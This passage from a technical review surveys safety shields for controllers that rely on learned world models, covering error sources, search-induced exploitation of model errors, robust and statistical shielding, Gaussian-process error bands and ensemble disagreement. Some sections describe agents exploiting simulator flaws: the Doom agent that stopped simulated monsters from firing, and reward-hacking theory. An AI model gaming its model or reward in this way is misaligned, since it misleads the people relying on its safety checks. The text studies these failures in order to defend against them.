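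*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows how an inherited error delays the shield. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the recordings. At the same turning rate, the faster car's turning circle has 1.5 times the radius, so the car has to start turning earlier to miss an obstacle. In their example, the existing latent safety filters did not respond strongly enough, and the car hit the obstacle.

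Testing whether the safety value satisfies its own equation doesn't necessarily expose such an error. On the ramp, the wrong values satisfy the equation perfectly because both sides of it use the wrong model. Cao and Bansal make the same point about shields that monitor the difference between the two sides. A small difference may show only that the safety value is consistent with an incorrect model. If the model is corrected, a shield that simulates full rollouts benefits at the next check, but a safety value and a backup policy keep the old errors until someone retrains them.

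### Other errors that lead to the same crash

A shield can clear an unsafe action even when its predictions of motion are correct. Wang and colleagues divide the work of a world-model system into six stages and attribute a failure to the earliest stage where something relevant to safety went wrong. The table applies their scheme to a car travelling at 20 m/s on the wet road, with an obstacle 41 m away in every row.

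| Stage | What goes wrong | Why the car crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Data and observations | The training data contain no wet roads. | The model uses 7 m/s² instead of 6, and the shield lets the car hold its speed. |
| State and memory | The distance sensor works, but the system's estimate puts the obstacle at 44 m. | The correct requirement of 43.3 m appears to fit, and the shield lets the car hold its speed. |
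| Dynamics and imagination | The data include wet roads, but the model still uses 7 m/s². | The shield lets the car hold its speed, as in the first row. |
| Evaluation and planning | The obstacle is a chain 3 m in front of a wall, and the test for failure covers only walls. | The shield correctly predicts a stop before the wall and ignores the chain. |
| Action and control | The shield correctly decides to brake, but the brakes respond half a second late. | The delay adds 10 m to the stopping distance. |
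| Feedback and update | The log records the task policy's action instead of the shield's. | A model retrained on the log predicts that a car holding its speed will slow down. |

A better model of the brakes would prevent the crashes in the first and third rows, but it wouldn't correct a wrong estimate of the present state. Such an error could occur with the opaque bottle in the experiment by Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, because a simulation that starts from the camera image may start with an empty bottle when the real one is full. Mootz and colleagues similarly conclude that a proven guarantee for the latent state doesn't automatically apply to the real system.

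A wrong test for failure is a separate problem. In the row with the chain, every predicted position is correct, but nobody told the shield that touching the chain counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from a hazard that the designers did specify but whose cost the model underestimates. More data on how cars move can't reveal a missing rule. When a classifier learns the test from examples, someone may have labelled the examples wrongly even though the prediction and the rule are both correct. The survey counts labels as part of the data, so this error belongs to the first stage.

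The last row describes an error that shields themselves make possible. Suppose the task policy proposes to hold the speed near a wall, the shield brakes instead, and the log records the proposed action with the safe stop that followed. A model retrained on many such entries would predict that holding the speed near a wall is safe, and the shield would begin to allow it. Wang and colleagues infer this danger from how the data are produced. They know of a study with evidence that the choice of recorded action affects how well a task policy learns, but it did not test a retrained world model.

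A collision alone doesn't show which of these errors came first. Investigators need a record of the observation, the estimated state, the predictions for the available actions, the executed action and the outcome. With this record, they can restart the simulation from the true state. If it now predicts the crash, the state estimate was wrong. If it predicts the right positions but reports no failure, the test is at fault. The model or its data are at fault only if the predicted positions are wrong. According to Wang and colleagues, studies of real systems often lack these intermediate records. They also found few experiments that measure both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the real risk of the plans chosen from its predictions.

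## How searching for a safe future selects the simulator's errors

A shield can use its simulation to check whether the system will stay safe after a proposed action under one fixed policy, such as full braking, or whether any safe sequence of actions exists. Bastani's shield makes the first check. The bounded-prescience shield makes the second by searching a game emulator for a path without a violation. Computing a safety value also makes the second check, because the value's equation takes the maximum over actions at every step. Gatekeeper lies in between, since it searches only for the moment at which one backup policy should take over.

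If the model is exact, the second question is better because it causes fewer false alarms. For example, a car that can't brake in time may still be able to steer around the obstacle. But if the model is inaccurate, each additional plan tested is another chance for a model error to make an unsafe action look safe.

Suppose an action would make a crash unavoidable, but the model has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly simulating any given follow-up plan as safe. A shield that simulates one fixed plan has a 2 per cent chance of passing the action. A shield that searches 100 plans passes the action if at least one of them looks safe. If the errors are independent, the probability that none looks safe is 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, so this shield has about an 87 per cent chance of passing the action.

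A stricter threshold helps less than one might expect when the shield searches many plans. Suppose every plan would end 1 m inside an obstacle, and the model's clearance error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m. A shield that requires a predicted clearance of 1 m passes a single plan only if the error exceeds 2 m, which has a probability of 2.3 per cent. With 100 independent plans, the probability that at least one passes is 90 per cent. Reducing that probability to 2.3 per cent would take a required clearance of 2.5 m, and the shield would then reject many safe actions.

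Statisticians call this effect the *optimizer's curse*: the option with the best estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high, even if the estimates are right on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the bias for programs that propose changes to themselves and keep those that seem to help. By the same formula, if the shield in the example accepted any plan with a positive predicted clearance, the average error would be 1.53 m for the accepted plans, although it is zero over all plans.

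### Errors that the plans share

In practice the errors aren't independent, because all the plans run in the same model. On the wet road, the model overestimates the brakes, so every plan that relies on braking looks safer than it is. If 100 plans had identical errors, all of them would look safe or none would, and the search would find a false escape only 2 per cent of the time. If they fell into ten independent groups, with identical errors within each group, the figure would be 18 per cent.

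Shared errors therefore make a false escape less likely than the 87 per cent suggests, but harder to recognize. When the model is wrong about the brakes, a hundred braking plans can all look safe, and their agreement adds no evidence that they are. Repeating one plan with different random draws doesn't help either. *Second Thoughts* (2026), which compares action sequences by repeated rollouts in a single world model, notes that the repeats estimate how much the outcome varies but do not remove any bias in the model.

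Fresh data may not expose the bias if they come from the same distribution as the old data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight line predicts the results of past treatments very accurately, but the treatment it ranks highest achieves nothing. Held-out data don't reveal the problem, because choosing the top-ranked treatment moves the decision to the one place where the line is badly wrong.

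### What harder search does in experiments

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured what happens as a planner searches longer in a learned world model. In one task, an agent had to pass through a door in a wall to reach a goal. In each round, the planner drew 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and used them to draw similar sequences for the next round. The researchers executed the current plan after every round. The success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

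For 122 problems, the search found a working plan in at least one round, but its final plan failed on 64 of them. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that at least one round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent.

The predicted cost barely distinguished failing plans from successful ones. Limiting each action to the range in the training data reduced the failure rate in the door task from 52 to 37 per cent. The remaining failures came from combinations of ordinary actions whose results the model predicted wrongly. Penalizing plans whose actions didn't match the predicted movement worked better and raised final success from 39 to 76 per cent.

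The same thing can happen when the error is in the test that judges the predictions. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a planner chose robot actions using a score learned from human preferences. Searching harder reduced the true return on every task except one. When the planner used a perfectly accurate score instead, searching harder maintained or improved the return on every task except one. A shield's failure classifier is also a learned score, so a search can find the states that it wrongly labels safe.

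These experiments measured success at a task, and other studies have found less exploitation of model errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) compared planners in two simulated tasks where a robot had to reach goals without touching hazards. The planners used world models learned from fixed recordings. Two planners only sampled action sequences. A hybrid planner started from a small sampled plan and improved it with the model's gradients, which indicate how each action should change to improve the prediction. One might expect the hybrid planner to reach the model's errors more directly.

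Younger compared the return the model predicted for each executed plan with the return the plan received. The predictions were too high for every planner, by about 2.1 to 2.6 on average depending on the planner and horizon. The hybrid planner's error was within the range of the sampling planners' errors at horizons of 10 and 20 steps, and 0.02 above that range at 30 steps, a difference that could be due to chance. Younger therefore found no evidence that the hybrid planner exploited the model more than the sampling planners did. Because all the planners search, the comparison doesn't show how much of their shared overestimation comes from searching. Younger attributes the overestimation to the way the model learned to estimate later rewards, which favours the better outcomes in the data.

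*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports small differences between predicted and actual return on a task where a two-link pendulum has to swing upright. It suggests that the short horizon and replanning at every step kept the differences small. Tian and colleagues' main results come from executing a whole plan without replanning, which may explain part of the contrast with *Dream-MPC*. But even with replanning, their penalty raised success from 70 to 81 per cent in a task where a robot arm moved a cube. Replanning also helps a shield less than it helps a task planner, because a robot can try again after a wasted move, but replanning can't prevent a crash once the shield has approved an action that makes it unavoidable.

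### Why a gap in return doesn't count false clearances

A model that misses no hazards can still overestimate the return by predicting too much progress towards the goal. A model can also miss a hazard with little effect on the average gap between predicted and actual return. If one plan in 1,000 led to a crash that the model didn't predict, and the crash reduced the return by 10 units, the average gap would grow by only 0.01.

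Younger's comparison also excludes all plans made shortly before a violation, which matter most here. It uses only steps at least 299 steps before the end of an episode, so that unseen later rewards don't distort the result, and episodes end at the first violation. With a required clearance of at least 0.1 m, about two thirds of the violations occurred in the first 300 steps, so those episodes contributed almost nothing to the comparison.

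Another of Younger's measurements comes closer. The planners used a learned barrier, a network that estimates the distance to the nearest hazard and limits how fast a plan may reduce that distance. When a plan satisfied the barrier in the model, a violation followed within the planning horizon on about one step in 2,000, compared with one in 30 when the plan didn't satisfy it. The hybrid planner had 12 violations without a warning in 720 episodes and the sampling planners had between 5 and 13, but these differences aren't statistically clear.

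For most planners, at least 93 per cent of violations followed a warning, which suggests that the barrier was useful. But a warning can come too late, as it did for the car on the wet road. Such a violation would still count as following a warning, even though it began with an action wrongly cleared as safe.

### Training is also a search

A shield that simulates only one backup policy can still suffer from selection if that policy was trained in the world model. Such training favours behaviour that scores well in simulation, whether or not it would score well in reality.

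In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a scene from the game Doom. The agent learned entirely inside a model of the game, and its inputs included the model's internal state. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), reports that in early experiments the agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some rollouts, although the monsters in the real game would have fired. If a shield had tested this policy in the same model, those rollouts would have contained no fireballs and given the shield no reason to intervene.

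With almost all randomness removed from the model, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Policies trained there usually got a perfect score in the model but did worse than random play in the real game. The agent never learned to dodge because it had nothing to dodge, so this second failure didn't require it to exploit the model.

In the learned shields described earlier, the backup policy and the safety value can both learn escapes that work only in the world model. A task policy trained in that model to avoid predicted violations can also learn dangerous actions that the model predicts are safe. If the shield then checks those actions with the same model, it may approve them because the task policy, backup policy and safety value all reflect the same error.

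Wang and colleagues warn that a model's value as an evaluator depends on its independence from the system it evaluates, and that shared data and representations can make components fail together. More real experience can expose an error that training has exploited, but if training uses only a fixed set of recordings, nothing exposes the error before deployment.

### When a model reverses the order of two policies

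*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical account of such failures. Let J_T(π) be the expected discounted return of policy π when the world behaves according to the transition model T. Two models T and T′ are *exploitable* for a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

If T is the real world and T′ is the learned model, the learned model prefers the policy that is worse in reality.

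For example, suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 for every step it keeps working. Button A never damages it, while each press of button B has a 0.01 probability of breaking it permanently. The learned model swaps the two buttons. With γ = 0.99, always pressing A has a true value of 100 and always pressing B about 50, but the model reverses these values. Its one-step predictions are off by only 0.01 in total variation distance, yet a planner that uses it chooses the button that eventually breaks the machine.

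The main theorem shows that such reversals are nearly unavoidable when the set of policies contains some policy together with all policies whose action probabilities differ slightly from it. Any two models are then exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof considers how small changes to a policy affect its value in each model. If some change raises the value in one model and lowers it in the other, then making a small change in that direction, and another in the opposite direction, produces two policies that the models rank differently. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, the models must rank all policies identically.

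Limiting the search to good policies doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the optimum. For finite sets of policies, there is no known simple rule for when a model can differ from reality without reversing the order of any pair. The paper's counterexample for finite sets has three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order, so model error can't reverse any pair.

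Large reversals, at least, can be ruled out. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for any state and action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The models can't disagree by more than ε in both directions if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11. The machine example has an effective horizon of 100, and its reversal is about 50. To keep reversals below 1 at that horizon, δ would have to be about 0.0001 in every state. The bound can't be improved, because the reversal in the machine example is as large as the bound allows.

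The definition adapts one for *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on a faulty reward function while doing badly on the intended one. Skalse and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For any two policies that an exploitable pair of models ranks in opposite orders, some faulty reward function would also reverse them in the real world. The converse is false, because if the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, and each policy always presses one particular button, a wrong reward function can reverse the policies but a wrong model of the consequences can't.

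For shields, the theorem implies that good average predictions don't ensure that training or search in the model will choose the safer of two backup policies. But it shows only that a reversal exists, not how often reversals occur, how large they typically are or whether an optimizer will find them. The proofs cover only finite sets of states and actions.

A shield compares risk with a limit, which is different from ranking policies. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent, and two policies have true risks of 2 and 30 per cent. If the model predicts 1 and 5 per cent, it ranks them correctly, but the shield clears both, including the dangerous one. If the true risks are 1 and 2 per cent and the model swaps them, the ranking is wrong, but the shield is still right to clear both. A shield that simulates only one fixed policy has nothing to rank, but its model can still be wrong about that policy.

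### Searching less

In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Arumugam, Abel and colleagues had already linked the danger to the number of policies under consideration. They bounded the loss from choosing the policy that an inaccurate model rates best in a limited set. This loss is at most the return lost because the set may not contain the best policy, plus twice the model's largest error about any policy in the set. Adding policies can reduce the first term but can only increase the second or leave it unchanged.

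Their experiment with a simulated lunar lander showed the trade-off. They trained policy networks with 1 to 2,000 hidden units in a learned model. Larger networks scored higher in the model across the whole range, but beyond about 250 units their scores in the real task fell.

Arumugam and colleagues examined three remedies. A planner can use a lower discount factor, which gives distant predictions less weight. It can plan as if some of its actions will be random, so that a plan can't depend on exploiting the model precisely. Or it can choose among simpler policies. In small random worlds, intermediate discount factors and amounts of randomness worked best, and planners could look further ahead when their models were more accurate.

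The first remedy is risky for a shield because discounting can hide distant failures. Planning with random actions is more promising because it rejects escapes that work only with perfect timing, though it also raises more false alarms. Choosing among simpler policies can mean giving the shield a short list of manoeuvres, such as braking straight, braking left and braking right. If each doomed manoeuvre has an independent 2 per cent chance of looking safe in simulation, at least one of three will look safe about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a hundred plans. The short list still can't protect against an error in the simulated brakes, because it affects all three manoeuvres.

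## Requiring safety under every dynamics the data allow

A shield can account for error in the simulated brakes by testing each action at every braking strength consistent with the evidence. Suppose engineers know only that the car brakes at between 5.5 and 7 m/s². The car is again travelling at 20 m/s, 41 m from the wall, and the task policy proposes to hold that speed for half a second. With the weakest brakes in the range, the car would need 10 + 20²/(2 × 5.5) ≈ 46.4 m to stop, so the shield rejects the action. Braking at once takes at most 36.4 m, so the backup policy is safe at any deceleration in the range, including the 6 m/s² of the wet road.

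Control engineers call such a check *robust*. It replaces each predicted state with a set of states that should contain the true one, and the sequence of sets is called a *tube*. For the braking car, the possible positions span 0.75 m after one second and 3 m after two. Once the car has stopped in every case, they span 7.8 m. The shield passes an action only if every set in the tube is safe and the last one lies entirely in the invariant set. If the tube contains the real path, the backup policy also keeps the real system safe, and Bastani's induction holds again.

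Requiring safety across the whole range causes more false alarms. If the brakes really achieve 7 m/s², holding the speed is safe at 38.6 m or more, but the shield blocks it at any distance below 46.4 m. The guarantee also depends on the evidence used to set the range, because it can fail if the true deceleration is below the range. Suppose the true deceleration is 5 m/s² and the wall is 47 m away. The shield lets the car hold its speed, because 46.4 m would be enough at 5.5 m/s². Half a second later the wall is 37 m away and the car needs 40 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 5.5 m/s.

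### Boxes around random rollouts

Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, extended model predictive shielding to systems with random disturbances. They assume that the next state is f(x, u) + w, where f is a known function of the state x and the action u. The disturbance w is random, with a mean of zero and a known distribution. It can stand for wind, for uncertainty about the robot's position or for mistakes in f. The check has four steps:

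1. The shield plans a path to an equilibrium, ignoring the disturbances. The backup policy follows this path and computes a new correction at every step.
2. It simulates N rollouts of the backup policy with random disturbances.
3. At each step, it fits a box around the N simulated deviations from the planned path. A box is one interval for each state variable.
4. It passes the action if the planned path stays safe with the boxes around it and the last box lies in the invariant set.

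The real state can still fall outside a box that contains every simulated state. Statistical learning theory gives a number of rollouts that makes this unlikely. With n state variables, a box misses at most a proportion ε of future states, with confidence 1 − δ, if

N ≥ (n log(2eN/n) + log(4/δ)) / ε²

For n = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is about 3,900 for one box. (The formula uses n as the measure of how flexible boxes are. The standard value is 2n, which would raise N to about 7,200.) By the published formula, a 20-step tube that contains the whole path with probability 0.9 takes about 3 million rollouts at the same confidence.

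Since this is too slow, Li and Bastani compute the boxes once, from a fixed starting state, and reuse them everywhere. They also estimate the invariant set from sampled rollouts instead of proving that it is invariant. They acknowledge that these shortcuts break the guarantee. Even without the shortcuts, the theorem covers only the next state, because an unusually large disturbance can occur at any step.

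The shield still prevented every failure in tests on a cart with a pole and on two kinds of particle moving among obstacles, across 50 scenarios with three random seeds each. Ordinary model predictive shielding, which simulates no disturbances, was only slightly safer than no shield. In the hardest task, the robust shield reduced the probability of reaching the goal by about 20 per cent.

### Testing whole rollouts instead

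A shield doesn't need to know the shape of the tube to decide whether an action is safe. Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, simulate K random rollouts and pass the action only if every one of them reaches the invariant set safely. If the true probability of failure is at least ε, the probability that all K rollouts succeed is at most (1 − ε)ᴷ. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

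K ≥ log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − ε))

For small ε, K grows roughly as 1/ε, while N in the box method grows as 1/ε². The table shows the average time per step on the cart with a pole. The times for the box method are estimates by Bastani and colleagues.

| ε and δ | Rollouts K | Testing whole rollouts | Fitting boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.15 s | 11.88 s |
| 0.05 | 59 | 0.39 s | 56.92 s |
| 0.01 | 459 | 3.03 s | 1,958 s |

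At equal confidence, the newer method is about 80 to 650 times faster, but it is still slow for a robot that has to act several times a second.

The proof assumes that disturbances have a known maximum size and that the dynamics and their derivatives are *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning they change at most in proportion to a change in the inputs. These assumptions make it possible to prove that a region around an equilibrium is invariant. Near the equilibrium, a linear controller reduces any deviation, while the disturbance and the error of the linear approximation add some back.

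Suppose the controller reduces a deviation to 80 per cent of its size at each step, and within a distance r of the equilibrium the disturbance and the error of the linear approximation together add at most 0.0075 + r². The region of radius r is invariant if 0.8r + 0.0075 + r² ≤ r, which is true for r between 0.05 and 0.15. In a smaller region the disturbance can push the system out, and in a larger one the linear approximation is too inaccurate to guarantee that the system stays inside. If the disturbance alone could add more than 0.01, no radius would satisfy the inequality, so the shield would have no invariant set and could never pass an action.

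The tolerance ε applies to a single check. To limit the risk over an endless run to ε, Bastani and colleagues reduce the tolerance at step t to 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), so that the tolerances add up to ε, and reduce δ in the same way. With ε = δ = 0.05, the first check takes 114 rollouts and the 200th about 18.5 million. They expect practical systems to keep the tolerance constant, which gives a guarantee for each step but not for the whole run.

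All the experiments used K = 59 rollouts, which corresponds to ε = δ = 0.05, although the paper prints 0.95. The shield prevented every failure in 100 random runs of each task, including the cart with a pole and a bicycle that had to pass two obstacles. It also did so when the researchers added normally distributed noise, which the proof doesn't cover because the noise has no maximum size. But in about half of the ordinary bicycle runs, the shield switched to the stabilizing controller and the bicycle made no further progress. With noise and obstacles four times as large, the shield almost never let the task policy act.

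A shield that treats model error as a random disturbance can miss the kind of error that causes the crash on the wet road. Suppose the shield simulates braking from 20 m/s and draws a new deceleration between 5.5 and 7 m/s² every half second. The high and low values mostly cancel out, so about 95 per cent of the simulated stops take between 30 and 34 m. But on a real road, weak brakes stay weak until the car has stopped. If the shield instead draws one deceleration for each rollout, about a quarter of the stops take more than 34 m.

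Bastani and colleagues' method allows this, because disturbances can be correlated within a rollout as long as the rollouts are independent of each other. But the guarantee then covers only the average risk over the assumed decelerations, and a car with the weakest brakes faces a higher risk at every check.

### Learning the error band from data

Both methods need someone to specify the disturbances in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, the shield learns a model and its error band from the agent's experience. A *Gaussian process* starts with a probability distribution over smooth functions and updates it to fit the recorded steps. For any state and action, it gives a normal distribution for the change in each state variable. The mean is the prediction, and the standard deviation sets the width of the error band.

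A recorded step influences a prediction more strongly the more similar its state and action are. Let d be the distance between the new input and a recorded one, in units of the *length scale*, a fitted number that expresses how quickly the outcome changes with the input. If there is one recorded step, with outcome y and no noise, the prediction at distance d has

mean = y exp(−d²/2)
variance = α²(1 − exp(−d²))

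where α² is the variance before any data. At d = 0, the prediction equals the recorded outcome and the band has no width. At d = 1, the standard deviation is already 80 per cent of α. At d = 3, it is almost equal to α and the mean is close to zero. Since the model predicts changes, a mean of zero says that the system will stay where it is. A shield that used only the mean would conclude that a car in an unfamiliar situation doesn't move. The wide band prevents this false clearance.

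To check an action, the shield has to carry the band through a whole rollout:

1. It starts with a normal distribution around the observed state, as wide as the sensor noise.
2. The backup policy is a linear function of the state, so the spread of possible states produces a normally distributed spread of actions.
3. The shield calculates the mean and variance of the next state over all these states and actions. The exact distribution isn't normal, so the shield replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.
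4. It repeats this for N steps. For each step, it computes an ellipsoid containing the states within z standard deviations of the mean, where a stricter tolerance requires a larger z.
5. It passes the action if all the ellipsoids are safe and the last lies in the invariant set.

A state is *ε-recoverable* if, with probability at least 1 − ε, the system can take one step of the task policy, then follow the backup policy for up to N steps, and stay safe and enter the invariant set. At step t, the shield lets the task policy act only if the current state passes the test for εₜ-recoverability.

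By the safety theorem, a system that starts in the invariant set stays safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − (ε₀ + … + ε_T). The proof follows Bastani's induction, except that each check carries a risk of εₜ and these risks add up. With εₜ = 10⁻⁴, a run of 200 steps is safe with probability at least about 0.98.

### How the band grows with the horizon

Every simulated step adds uncertainty, but the band doesn't have to keep growing. Let Σ be the variance of a state variable, Σ_Δ the variance of its change in the next step, and C the covariance between the two. The new variance is Σ + Σ_Δ + 2C. If the backup policy corrects deviations, a state that is too high tends to come down. This makes C negative, so the band can shrink.

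Suppose each step adds an independent error with standard deviation s. The table shows the standard deviation after 20 steps in three cases.

| What happens to an existing deviation at each step | Standard deviation after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| The backup policy removes a fifth of it | 1.7s |
| It stays the same | 4.5s |
| It grows by a fifth | 58s |

With a good corrective policy, the band would be almost the same width for a horizon of 100 steps as for one of 20. If deviations grow, as they do when a pole tips over and nothing corrects it, the band soon covers unsafe states and the shield rejects every action. All three methods therefore simulate a backup policy that reacts to deviations, not a fixed sequence of actions. But correction has limits. If a car is already braking as hard as it can, no stronger action is left, so the band widens until the car stops.

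A shorter horizon keeps the band narrower and reduces the computation, but it also gives the backup policy less time to reach the invariant set. In the Gaussian-process experiments, lengthening the horizon beyond a certain point usually made no significant difference to how often the shield intervened.

### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem about ellipsoids requires the Gaussian process to be *well calibrated*, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true state stays within a stated multiple of the predicted spread at every step of the rollout. This is plausible if the model's inputs include everything that affects the outcome. But if the inputs are the speed and the brake command, without the road surface, and all the recorded roads were dry, the model will predict a deceleration of 7 m/s² with a narrow band even on a wet road. More data from dry roads would make the band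 narrower.

The calculation also ignores that one modelling mistake can cause errors in the same direction at several steps. Over six braking steps, independent speed errors of size s typically combine to about 2.4s. If the brakes are weaker than the model predicts at every step, errors of the same size add up to 6s.

Replacing the exact distribution with a normal one is safe only if the two are similar. The researchers tested this with 5,000 sampled rollouts per task. In the first of four tasks with obstacles, the samples failed at least one of two normality tests at 13 of 21 steps, including every step from the 12th on. The other three tasks share one set of results, in which the samples failed at 13 of 20 steps. The measured departures from normality are small, and the researchers suggest that their approximate sampling may explain some of them. But the shield relies on the tolerance of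 one in 10,000, and 5,000 samples give little information about events that rare.

The proof also has two gaps in how it counts risk. First, the default ellipsoid extends to z = 3.82 standard deviations, a value suited to a single variable. With four state variables, it misses about 0.6 per cent of a normal distribution instead of the intended 0.01 per cent. This matters less if the safe set has only a few flat boundaries, because the probability of crossing any one of them depends on a single combination of variables. Second, the proof applies the tolerance to each simulated step separately but then uses it for the whole rollout. Li and Bastani add up the risks of all the steps. Doing the same here, with 20 simulated steps, would raise the bound on the failure probability of a 200-step run from 0.02 to 0.4.

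Finally, the method assumes that a backup policy and its invariant set already exist. The researchers computed both from the equations of the simulated systems, so the shield used learned dynamics for its rollouts but relied on known dynamics for the safe end state. An engineer with a machine whose dynamics are unknown would need another way to find the invariant set.

### Results and computing cost

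In the experiments, the Gaussian-process shield was much safer than these bounds suggest. At the end of training, it prevented all failures in all ten tasks, averaged over five training runs per task. The versions of model predictive shielding by Bastani and by Banerjee and colleagues were equally safe, but they were given the exact dynamics and faced no disturbances or sensor noise. *Constrained policy optimization*, a method that limits only the expected number of violations, was fully safe in two of the ten tasks. It sometimes earned much more reward than the Gaussian-process shield. When the cart had to move while balancing its pole, it earned 152 with a safety probability of 0.98, while the shield earned 31.

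Early in training, poor calibration made the shield less reliable and led to temporary safety violations. The guarantee therefore applies only once the model has enough data.

The most complex task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables. The researchers could confirm only a very small invariant set, and they did so with random rollouts rather than a proof. With a horizon of 100 steps, the shield classified nearly every state as unrecoverable and intervened at every step. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and earned the full 1,000 points for doing so, but the task policy never controlled it. The researchers conclude that such systems need backup policies, possibly learned ones, that can stabilize the robot over a larger region.

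An advantage of calculating the band with formulas is that a stricter tolerance costs no extra time, because only z changes. Testing sampled rollouts at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and 99 per cent confidence would take about 46,000 rollouts for each check. With 1,000 recorded steps of the cart with a pole, checking one action took the following times:

| Horizon | Gaussian formulas | 5,000 sampled rollouts |
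|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.75 s | 6.9 s |
| 20 steps | 1.65 s | 35.6 s |
| 100 steps | 6.5 s | 115.8 s |

Even the faster method would be too slow for the braking car, which needs a decision every half second. The computation required for an exact Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of recorded steps. Approximations that summarize the data with a few hundred representative points reduce this computation, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* still predicts difficulties beyond about 20 state variables.

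### Rules about sequences of events

Some safety rules depend on the past. In the submarine game Seaquest, one might require the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A single game state doesn't show whether the submarine has broken this rule. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends recovery-based shielding to such rules by adding an *automaton*, a simple machine with a finite number of memory states. The automaton for the diver rule has 31 states, enough to track the deadline. The game state and the automaton state together form a new state, and breaking the rule means entering a failure state in this larger system.

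The shield passes an action if the probability of ever failing is below the tolerance when the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. RECREG can obtain this probability in three ways:

- **Exact:** The transition probabilities are known, and the shield calculates the risk from them.
- **Model-based:** The shield estimates the transition probabilities by counting what happened after each action in each state.
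- **Model-free:** The shield learns the risk directly from experience without a model of the transitions.

The exact version can guarantee safety from the start of training if the backup policy is safe enough in every initial state. The model-based version requires enough data to keep the error within the tolerance, rather than carrying an error band through its rollouts. The limit on the one-step error is again ε′/H for a horizon of H steps, where ε′ is the error allowed in the estimated risk. The number of visits needed grows with (H/ε′)², multiplied by the number of states and a logarithmic factor. With H = 30 and ε′ = 0.01, (H/ε′)² is 9 million, and doubling the horizon quadruples it.

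In practice, far less data was often enough. In small simulated worlds, RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost all cases, and most exceptions were in larger worlds that were harder to explore and estimate. A total risk budget can also be less restrictive than an equal share for each step. Goodall and Belardinelli subtract only the immediate risk of each action from the budget, because subtracting later risk too would count it again at the following steps. With this rule and exact probabilities, RECREG earned more reward in four tasks than ProbShield, an earlier method that divides the risk among the possible next states. In one of these tasks, RECREG's measured safety was 0.951, below the required 0.96 but within the margin of error.

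For Seaquest played from images, RECREG uses DreamerV3 as its world model. Its agents earned more reward than the comparison agents under both rules tested and committed few violations. Any guarantee here depends on the neural network's accuracy, and the shield has no error band to show where the network is not accurate enough.

An ensemble of neural networks can provide such a band. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer et al., 2024) uses several probabilistic networks as the learned model in which it checks actions. Networks trained separately on the same data tend to make similar predictions where data are plentiful and different ones elsewhere, so a shield can require an action to be safe under every network's predictions. If three networks predict that the car will decelerate at 5.6, 6.1 and 6.8 m/s², holding the speed needs up to 45.7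 m, so the shield refuses it when only 41 m are available. But the true value may lie outside the range of predictions. If all the recordings come from dry roads, all three networks may predict about 7 m/s² on a wet one, and the shield will let the car hold its speed.

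## Detecting at run time that the model cannot be trusted

A shield can also use an ensemble to detect unreliable predictions. UNISafe, which Seo and colleagues introduced in 2025, treats an action as a failure if the networks in an ensemble disagree too much about its outcome. This requires only a score that is high where the model is unreliable and a threshold for that score, rather than the bound on the model's error that guaranteed error bands require.

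### Measuring disagreement

UNISafe builds on the latent safety filter, which has a world model, a failure classifier and a safety value. After training the world model, Seo and colleagues train five to ten smaller networks on the same recordings, each starting from different random weights. Each network takes a latent state and an action and predicts a normal distribution over the next latent state.

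An ensemble of complete world models would be harder to train, because a world model keeps changing its latent states while it learns to predict them. The smaller networks learn from a finished world model, whose latent states no longer change. They are also fast enough for the shield to compute a latent state and its uncertainty in under 0.1 seconds.

Seo and colleagues want to measure only epistemic uncertainty, because an outcome that depends on chance is not necessarily unfamiliar. They use the *Jensen–Rényi divergence*, which is based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is the entropy of the networks' pooled predictions minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The first term measures total uncertainty and the second measures the part that the networks estimate is due to chance, so the difference measures how much the networks disagree.

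For two networks that predict a single number with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by Δ, their version of the divergence is

D = log( 2 / (1 + exp(−Δ²/4σ²)) )

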